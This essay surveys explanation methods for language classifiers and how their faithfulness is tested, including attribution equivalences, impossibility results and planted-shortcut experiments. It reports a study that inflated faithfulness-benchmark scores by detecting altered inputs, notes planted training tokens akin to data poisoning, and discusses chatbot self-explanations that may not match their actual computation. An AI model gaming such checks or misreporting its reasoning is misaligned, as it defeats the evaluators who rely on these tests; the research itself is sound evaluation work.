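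Han and colleagues use their framework to recommend methods. They think a good explanation of a linear model should recover its weights. For the earlier example y = 0.1x₁ + 2x₂ at (50, 1), plain gradients do this, while the other cluster gives the contributions 5 and 2. For continuous data, they therefore prefer plain gradients, SmoothGrad or C-LIME, or modified versions of the methods that multiply by the input. I don't find this convincing as a general rule, because 5 and 2 are also correct and someone may want to know the contributions.

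Their *no free lunch theorem* is more useful. If a linear explanation fits a non-linear model well in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least as big as that of the best linear approximation to the model over all inputs. It therefore makes no sense to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood, and two explanations can disagree even though each is accurate within its own neighbourhood.

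The framework unifies parts of only two of the five families. It excludes guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and DeepLIFT, and it doesn't cover training examples or internal components.

### Where the scores agree and where they separate

We can see how far the equivalence goes by applying four methods to three small functions, with a baseline of 0. Each cell gives the scores of x₁ and x₂.

| Method | 0.1x₁ + 2x₂ at (50, 1) | x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) |
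|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 5 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 and 2 | ½ and ½ | ⅔ and ⅓ |
| Leave-one-out | 5 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | 5 and 2 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

All four methods agree on the linear function. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so measuring it at the input or along a path gives the same result. Removing x₁ always lowers the output by 5, whether or not x₂ is present.

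For x₁x₂, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 1 at the input, so gradient × input gives 1. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), this gradient rises steadily from 0 to 1, so integrated gradients average it to ½. The other two methods give the same scores as in the earlier case where "mediocre" and "bad" were both necessary.

Each method here matches one from the other family. Gradient × input and leave-one-out both measure the effect of changing one feature while the other stays fixed, so both count the interaction twice, and each method's scores sum to 2. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide the output of 1 between the features. The same pairs match for any function that is a sum of products of different features.

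The paired methods no longer match in the last column. When each feature is either 0 or 1, x₁²x₂ and x₁x₂ have identical outputs. Leave-one-out and Shapley values use only those outputs, so they give the same result for both functions. The gradient methods give x₁ more credit in x₁²x₂ because they also depend on how the output changes at intermediate values. That is an advantage if x₁ is the brightness of a pixel, but if x₁ represents the presence of a word, the extra credit reflects inputs that never occur.

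### What the impossibility theorems add

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some methods from different families also share a serious weakness. The theorem applies to every method that satisfies completeness and a version of linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

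Suppose someone wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Here are two models with one feature x, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

- Model A outputs x, so it rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1.

Both outputs increase by 1 between the baseline and the input, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both models. But raising x a little further would raise the output of A and lower that of B. If x were an applicant's income and the output the chance of getting a loan, the applicant couldn't tell from the score whether earning slightly more would raise or lower that chance.

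The theorem generalizes this. Let the specificity of a test be its worst-case chance of recognizing one kind of local behaviour, such as a rising output, and its sensitivity the worst-case chance of recognizing another, such as a falling one. For any test that uses only the scores of a complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no such test is guaranteed to beat guessing. The proof requires that some of the baseline lie outside the region of interest, and that the models be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight segments elsewhere, as moderately large ReLU networks are. Linear models are an exception, and plain gradients do answer the question for sufficiently small changes.

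A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both for choosing whether to raise or lower a feature and for predicting whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

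This is good evidence against a common way of reading the scores. In a study of clinical trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, for example, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem doesn't show that the scores are wrong as a division of the difference from the baseline, which is what they measure. A method that the theorem doesn't cover can still have the same problem. Leave-one-out is not complete, since its scores for x₁x₂ sum to 2 instead of 1, but it also gives x a score of 1 in both models above.

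Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the question and then querying the model directly. In one example with ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect over 90 percent of the cases in which a small change matters, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concludes that we can learn nothing definite about a complex model from local post-hoc explanations unless we can also assume that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. An auditor would need both the explanation and evidence for that assumption.

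### Methods that combine families

Some methods combine evidence from several families. One such method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. A weight of 0.8 with a gradient of 0.01 then scores 0.008, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 2 scores 0.2. This is gradient × input applied to an internal quantity, and it addresses the objection that a large attention weight may have little effect on the output.

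Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the result of activation patching, which copies a component's value from a clean run into a corrupted one. The estimate for a component with activation a is

(a in the clean run − a in the corrupted run) × gradient of the output in the corrupted run

If the activation is 3 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect of patching it is 1. According to Zhang and colleagues, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate this effect for every component. But the estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly with the activation. Where the output is saturated, the estimated effect is 0 even if the actual patch would change the output a lot.

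Anthropic's *attribution graphs*, from 2025, combine learned features, linear attribution and interventions. The method replaces part of the model with features that resemble those of a sparse autoencoder. It then fixes the attention weights at their values for one prompt, which makes one feature's direct effect on another linear. The score of a connection is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its link to the second, and the four methods compared above would all give the same score.

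The graph describes a modified copy of the model, so the researchers test it by changing features in the original. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led through features for Texas to the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". However, because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to particular words.

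### Other ways to divide the field

If methods can combine families, a different classification might work better. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020), by Danilevsky and colleagues, sorts explanations into a grid by whether they are local or global and whether they are self-explaining or post-hoc. Madsen and colleagues start from the older division between intrinsic and post-hoc methods. They describe it as a disagreement between people who believe that only models designed to be explained can be explained and people who believe this restriction is unnecessary.

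In the three newer families, developers train a model so that an existing explanation method becomes faithful to it, train it so that faithfulness is easy to measure, or have it explain itself. The same explanation method can therefore belong to different families, depending on the model. Leave-one-out is post-hoc for an ordinary classifier, but it belongs to the family that makes faithfulness measurable if the model was trained to accept masked words.

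| Method | Lyu and colleagues | Danilevsky and colleagues | Madsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Model-internal structures | Local, self-explaining | Intrinsic |
| LIME | Counterfactual intervention | Local, post-hoc | Post-hoc |
| Decision tree | Self-explanatory | Global, self-explaining | Intrinsic |
| Chatbot's explanation of its answer | Self-explanatory | Local, self-explaining | Self-explaining |

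The row for attention shows a real disagreement. Two of the classifications treat attention weights as part of the model's own explanation because the model computes them during the prediction. Lyu and colleagues classify them as post-hoc because an analyst has to infer from them what mattered. I think their choice is better, given the evidence that high weights don't always fall on important words.

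For chatbots, however, Madsen and colleagues' distinction is more useful. A decision tree's rules are its computation, whereas a chatbot's explanation is text that may not describe its computation at all. Lyu and colleagues put both in one family because both explanations come from the model, but we can't tell from an explanation's source what kind of evidence it provides.

Lists of techniques can also sort them by several properties at once. *INTERACTION* (2022) lists five techniques: feature importance, surrogate models, examples, provenance (showing steps of the prediction process) and declarative induction (producing readable representations such as rules). LIME fits a surrogate model and produces feature importance scores, so it belongs in two of these categories. Lyu and colleagues similarly criticize classifications that list "example-based", "local" and "global" as alternatives, since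 an explanation by examples can also be local.

*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) avoids the problem by classifying each step of a method instead of the whole method. A step can interpret the data, read the model's structure, record the model's outputs, carry out further analysis, or select and present the findings. A rule in a model's own rule list comes from reading the model's structure, while an identical rule in a tree fitted to another model comes from further analysis. A language model's stated reasons count only as claims until other evidence supports them.

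This scheme suits attribution graphs well because they involve several steps. But it labels both gradients and deletion tests "further analysis", so readers can't tell from the label whether anyone changed the input. There is also little evidence yet that different people would apply the scheme consistently, since Zhong alone coded the three test cases and the study included no users.

### What the families still separate

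Zhong says that a common procedure doesn't make different explanations equivalent as claims. This is also the best defense of treating the five families as distinct. SHAP and Data Shapley use the same formula, but neither can replace the other, because SHAP runs a trained model on altered texts and Data Shapley trains models on different data. SHAP can go wrong because a text with missing words is unusual, and Data Shapley can go wrong because training twice on the same data can give different models.

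The difference matters even when two methods explain the same thing. The small ripples that distorted the integrated gradients of "great" and "love" would change a leave-one-out score by no more than 0.002. If a discriminatory model is built to fool LIME and SHAP, an auditor could still detect the discrimination from the model's gradient at a real applicant's data. An auditor who treated gradients and deletion tests as interchangeable might skip the one that would expose the problem.

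Evidence from different places can also be complementary. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model whose feature scores show no reliance on sensitive features, although some of its neurons encode biased patterns. Intervening on those neurons could show whether they affect the prediction.

The families are useful for describing evidence but a poor guide to how independent two results are. If integrated gradients and SHAP both rank "great" first, they confirm each other less than their being in different families implies, because both divide up the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline. A more informative result would be that replacing "great" with several ordinary words lowers the model's confidence, and that restoring the internal representation of "great" then brings it back.

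## How to tell which explanation is faithful

Nobody has a readable list of a model's actual reasons to compare an explanation against, so researchers test for things that should be true if the explanation is faithful. Each test depends on assumptions about how models work.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions beneath the tests in the literature:

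- The *model assumption*: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- The *prediction assumption*: a model makes similar predictions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- The *linearity assumption*: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

They described these assumptions without defending them, and all three have counterexamples. Lyu and colleagues reject the model assumption, using sorting algorithms as a counterexample. One program can sort a list by repeatedly picking out the smallest remaining number, and another by splitting the list, sorting each half and merging the halves. Both produce the same output for every list, but a correct explanation of one program would be wrong for the other.

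Their counterexample to the prediction assumption is two cat photographs that differ only in fur length. A classifier could recognize one cat by its body and the other by its ears, with similar confidence. The linearity assumption fails for "not great", where the effect of "not" depends on "great".

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models that predicted almost the same labels as the original model but had very different attention weights. This counts against attention as a faithful explanation only if both models reached their predictions in the same way. If they didn't, each model's weights could still be faithful to that model.

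### Six kinds of test

Lyu and colleagues sort the existing tests into six kinds.

| Kind of test | What a faithful explanation should do | Survey's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | Satisfy certain principles, such as changing when the model's weights become random | Yes |
| Prediction | Help an observer predict the model's outputs | Yes, but not with human observers |
| Robustness | Stay similar when inputs and outputs are similar | No |
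| Perturbation | Pick out features whose removal changes the output | Only with caution |
| Known ground truth | Match reasons that researchers built into the task or model | Yes |
| Human judgement | Match the reasons people would give | No, because it measures plausibility |

The survey recommends using more than one kind of test, since most of them can expose an unfaithful explanation but can't prove that one is faithful. For instance, an axiom might require that if "great" has a positive score, removing the word lowers the probability of "positive". Breaking this rule makes a method suspect, but a method may obey it and still get the size of the score wrong. The survey accepts randomization checks as axioms but not implementation invariance, which depends on the model assumption.

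Testing an axiom can also depend on another explanation method. For example, one axiom for written explanations requires that the input words that matter for predicting the label also matter for generating the explanation. Researchers measured both kinds of importance with gradients, so the test is only as reliable as gradients are at measuring importance.

### Predicting the model's answers

An explanation's *simulatability* is how well an observer can use it to predict the model's outputs. The observer can be a person, another model or a fixed rule, such as adding up the importance scores and comparing the total with a threshold. Lyu and colleagues consider a fixed rule the most rigorous because it adds no outside knowledge.

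Other observers can exploit *label leakage*, where the wording of an explanation gives away the answer, as with the templates in e-SNLI. In the extreme case, the explanation is just the label, which makes the model's answer perfectly predictable without explaining anything. A second model can also learn cues that people would miss, such as a punctuation mark. People may fail to predict the model's answer because they don't understand a faithful explanation, or they may predict the answer they think is correct.

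Rejecting every explanation that leaks its label would be a mistake, because it is hard to explain a contradiction without using a negative word. One remedy, from 2020, averages the results for leaking and non-leaking explanations separately, then takes the mean of the two averages. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 20 percentage points, while the other 10 don't help. The average gain is 18 points before the correction and 10 after it. The correction does nothing if all the explanations leak.

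Another remedy is to show the observer explanations only during training, then test its predictions without them. A third is to reward explanations only for information that is in neither the question nor the answer. If a model says that people go hiking to "enjoy nature", the explanation "people go hiking to enjoy nature" scores low, while a definition of hiking as a long walk across the country scores higher. But that definition could come from a dictionary, so it contains no information about the model.

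*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* largely avoids the problem because its observers already know the model's original answer and have to predict its answer to a similar question. An explanation that only repeats the original answer doesn't help them. But the new question has to be close to the original one. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation compares their weights. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer also needs to know what weight the model would give for the bill.

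### Stable explanations and useful explanations

If two nearly identical reviews get the same label but different explanations, the explanation method may be unreliable, or the model may have relied on different words in each review. Robustness tests can't distinguish these cases. They are also hard to apply to text, because replacing a word with a synonym may change the model's representation considerably.

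Tests of whether explanations help people with a task can mislead as well. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the sensible-looking highlights, even though none of them would reflect the classifier's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to tests that use the correct labels, since a faithful explanation has to account for a model's mistakes too.

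### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The most popular perturbation measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a collection of language tasks in which people marked the parts of each text that support the answer. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction. For any rationale,

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

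For example, if the probability is 0.95 on the full text, 0.40 without the rationale and 0.90 with the rationale alone, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

The two measures can rate the same rationale very differently. For the classifier that calls a review negative if it contains "mediocre" or "bad", the rationale "bad" in "mediocre, maybe even bad" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because the word alone produces the same answer. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst result here, because "mediocre" still produces that answer when "bad" is removed. The whole review would always have perfect sufficiency as a rationale, so a fair comparison also has to control for the rationale's length.

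Many methods score every word instead of selecting a rationale. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) therefore treats the highest-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words as rationales in turn and averages the results, as ERASER does.

Perturbation tests tend to favour perturbation methods. Suppose a test removes each method's top word and measures the fall in probability. Leave-one-out ranks words by exactly this fall, so no other method can beat it. According to Lyu and colleagues, a common measure that removes more words also reduces to leave-one-out under certain limits on the number of features. One can also search directly for the words that give the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness. Such tests therefore measure how closely other explanations agree with one kind that is assumed to be true.

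Unless researchers retrain the model, as in ROAR, the altered texts may also be unlike its training data, and developers can exploit the difference between complete and altered texts to raise their scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) does this with an algorithm that detects the test's altered inputs. On a set of medical questions, it raised the comprehensiveness of attention weights from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of random scores from 0.05 to 0.65. LIME scored 0.16 without the trick. The models' F1 scores on the task didn't change, so checking only those would not have revealed the manipulation.

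### Planting a known reason

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a known reason into a model's training data. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added rules to two sets of film reviews and one of online comments. They used invented tokens that didn't occur in the original texts, in three kinds of *shortcut*:

- *Single token*: one token indicates label 0 and another indicates label 1.
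- *Token in context*: these tokens determine the label only if a further invented token is present.
- *Ordered pair*: two tokens are present, and their order determines the label.

They created each example by inserting the tokens at random positions in a real text and setting the label according to the rule. These examples made each data set 20 percent larger. For the rules that need two tokens, they also put a single token into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that one token alone would be neither unusual nor informative.

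They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. Models trained on the expanded data were at least 99.7 percent accurate on new texts with planted tokens, while models trained on the original data got 50 percent, the same as guessing. So the planted tokens had to be the most important ones.

The table gives the share of shortcut tokens that each method ranked at the top for short film reviews. "At the top" means first for the single-token rule and in the first two for the other rules.

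| Method | Model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient vector | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| | BERT | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
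| | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The simplest method found nearly all the planted tokens in BERT but only about half of those in the LSTM's two-token shortcuts. Gradient × input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. LIME was the most consistent across the two models.

Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient vector, instead of taking the vector's length, reduced the single-token result from 0.99 to about 0.4. Positive and negative numbers cancel in an average, so (3, −3) averages 0 but has a length of 4.2. For integrated gradients on longer reviews, the single-token result was 0.99 with a placeholder baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with the token that fills unused space.

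Bastings and colleagues recommend the length of the gradient to people who want to know whether a simple combination of tokens determines BERT's answer. Their results support this, although each came from a single training run. The method may not be the best for ordinary predictions, where many words contribute a little. In Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's masking test on film reviews, which used the closely related RoBERTa, the length of the gradient did much worse than integrated gradients. That test depends on the ranking of all the words, whereas only the top one or two count in the test by Bastings and colleagues.

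### Comparisons across families

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova et al., 2020) compared three gradient-based methods with leave-one-out, sampled Shapley values and LIME on three tasks and three kinds of network, including BERT. It measured faithfulness by masking 10 percent of the words, then 20 percent and so on, starting with the most important, and recording how far the model's performance fell.

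This test should favour methods that remove words, but the gradient-based methods did best. That is stronger evidence for them than success in a test designed around gradients would have been. However, the masked texts could have been unlike the models' training data, so the result doesn't show which method best explains predictions on complete texts.

Another of their measures compares networks trained from different random starting points. If two networks have similar activations for a text, the explanations of their predictions should be similar. This improves on the model assumption because it doesn't infer similar reasoning from similar outputs. But activations averaged over neurons and layers are a crude summary of how a network reached its answer. No method did best for every model and task.

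The study and the shortcut experiment used the name "gradient × input" for different calculations, which is why their results on BERT seem to disagree. Bastings and colleagues added up the products of gradient and input for each token. Atanasova and colleagues tried both the average of these products and the length of the vector they form. For a given model, adding and averaging rank the tokens identically. Both studies found that this version did badly on BERT; only the version based on length did well.

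The two comparisons cover only the backpropagation and counterfactual families, and only for models much smaller than today's chatbots. Neither includes similar training examples, attention weights or written explanations.

### How often methods disagree

Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the word "eastwood" gets the highest score by gradient length and the lowest by both gradient × input and LIME. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names would not know from these scores whether it did.

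Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about such conflicts. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees paid little attention to differences in the scores, which aren't on the same scale, but cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

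Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

|top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

*Rank agreement* counts only the top features that are in the same position in both explanations. If the top three words are "great", "love" and "movie" in one explanation and "love", "great" and "I" in another, feature agreement is ⅔ and rank agreement is 0.

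"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six explanation methods on four data sets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed across all types of model and data. The study then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86 percent of their responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

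Checking whether two explanations agree can't prove either one right or wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods a training goal and lets developers choose how much agreement they want. The agreement may be genuine if training has made the model closer to linear, because many methods give the same scores for linear functions. But the explanations would then describe the new model, not the one whose explanations conflicted.

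### Testing the tests

Measures of faithfulness conflict too. Chan and colleagues found that, for the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", leave-one-out ranked first among four methods on sufficiency and LIME ranked last. The two swapped places when the measure was the smallest share of top-ranked words whose removal changes the label.

To compare such measures, they defined *diagnosticity*. If u and v are two explanations of the same prediction, the diagnosticity of a measure F is

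D(F) = P(F ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Calculating this requires pairs in which one explanation is known to be more faithful. Chan and colleagues used random scores for v and scores from LIME, leave-one-out, plain gradients or integrated gradients for u. They proved that if each pair has a less than ε probability of being in the wrong order, the estimate's error is also less than ε.

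Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best of the six measures, and those based on whether the label changes did worst. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were also quick to compute. For a 200-word review, comprehensiveness requires running the model on the original and five altered versions, while a measure that removes each word separately requires about 200 runs.

This is a useful minimum check, but distinguishing LIME's scores from random ones is much easier than deciding whether LIME or integrated gradients is more faithful. The pairs also depend on the methods whose faithfulness is in dispute. As Lyu and colleagues point out, if we already knew which explanations were more faithful, we wouldn't need the measures.

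Even the minimum check can be hard to pass. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports an average diagnosticity of 0.394 for a normalized version of comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency. Measures that account for the size of each word's importance score reached 0.529 and 0.462. Random guessing would score 0.5 without ties, so these results give little reason to trust any of the four measures to decide a close comparison.

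Written explanations have no obvious equivalent of random scores. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) solves this by editing models. Suppose a model answers "no" to "Is Rihanna a researcher?" because it has stored the fact that she is a singer. If researchers change the stored occupation to "lawyer", the answer is still "no", but an explanation that mentions singing should now score lower than one that mentions law. This comparison is an improvement because it doesn't rely on any existing explanation method, but it assumes the edit worked. A model might repeat the new fact but still use the old one to answer.

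Faithfulness measures still conflict in recent work on large language models. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two measures to choose a model's best explanations as examples for its prompts. The measures often disagreed substantially, which changed the choice of examples and how much they helped. Choosing by faithfulness raised accuracy slightly on average but lowered it for some models and tasks.

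Researchers also disagree about whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that faithfulness improved steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. It cites earlier studies with positive, mixed and negative results. These studies used different tests, which may explain the conflicting results as much as differences between the models do. Sun concludes that no single measure is enough for every task.

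### What an agreed standard would need

A standard would have to define faithfulness before anyone runs a test. For written explanations, it would have to specify whether they need causal or only explanatory faithfulness, a distinction also drawn in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024). For importance scores, it would have to specify the comparison, including what replaces a removed word.

The standard would also need examples where the reasons for the prediction are known but harder to find than one invented token. These should include reasons that only work together and reasons that can replace each other. The tests should cover several kinds of model, each trained more than once. Keeping some examples secret would make it harder to build models or methods that only do well on the test. Jacovi and Goldberg are probably right that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, so people would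 have to agree on how many failures are acceptable for a given use.

To compare all five families, researchers could plant a reason that each family can reveal. For example, they could add a rare word to 200 training reviews and label all of them positive, regardless of content. After confirming that the model has learned this rule, they could use each family to explain why a negative review containing the word gets a positive label.

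Similarity-based methods would gain support if they returned the planted reviews and retraining without those reviews reversed the label. Analysis of internal structures would gain support if it found the component through which the planted word affects the prediction without researchers specifying what to look for. Backpropagation methods would gain support if they succeeded on different networks with the same settings, since the best version for BERT did poorly on the LSTM. Deleting a single planted word would almost certainly change the label, so counterfactual methods would need a harder test, such as two planted words that are each enough to produce the label. Self-explanations would gain the most support if models mentioned a planted reason that reflects badly on them, such as an applicant's gender, without being trained to report it.
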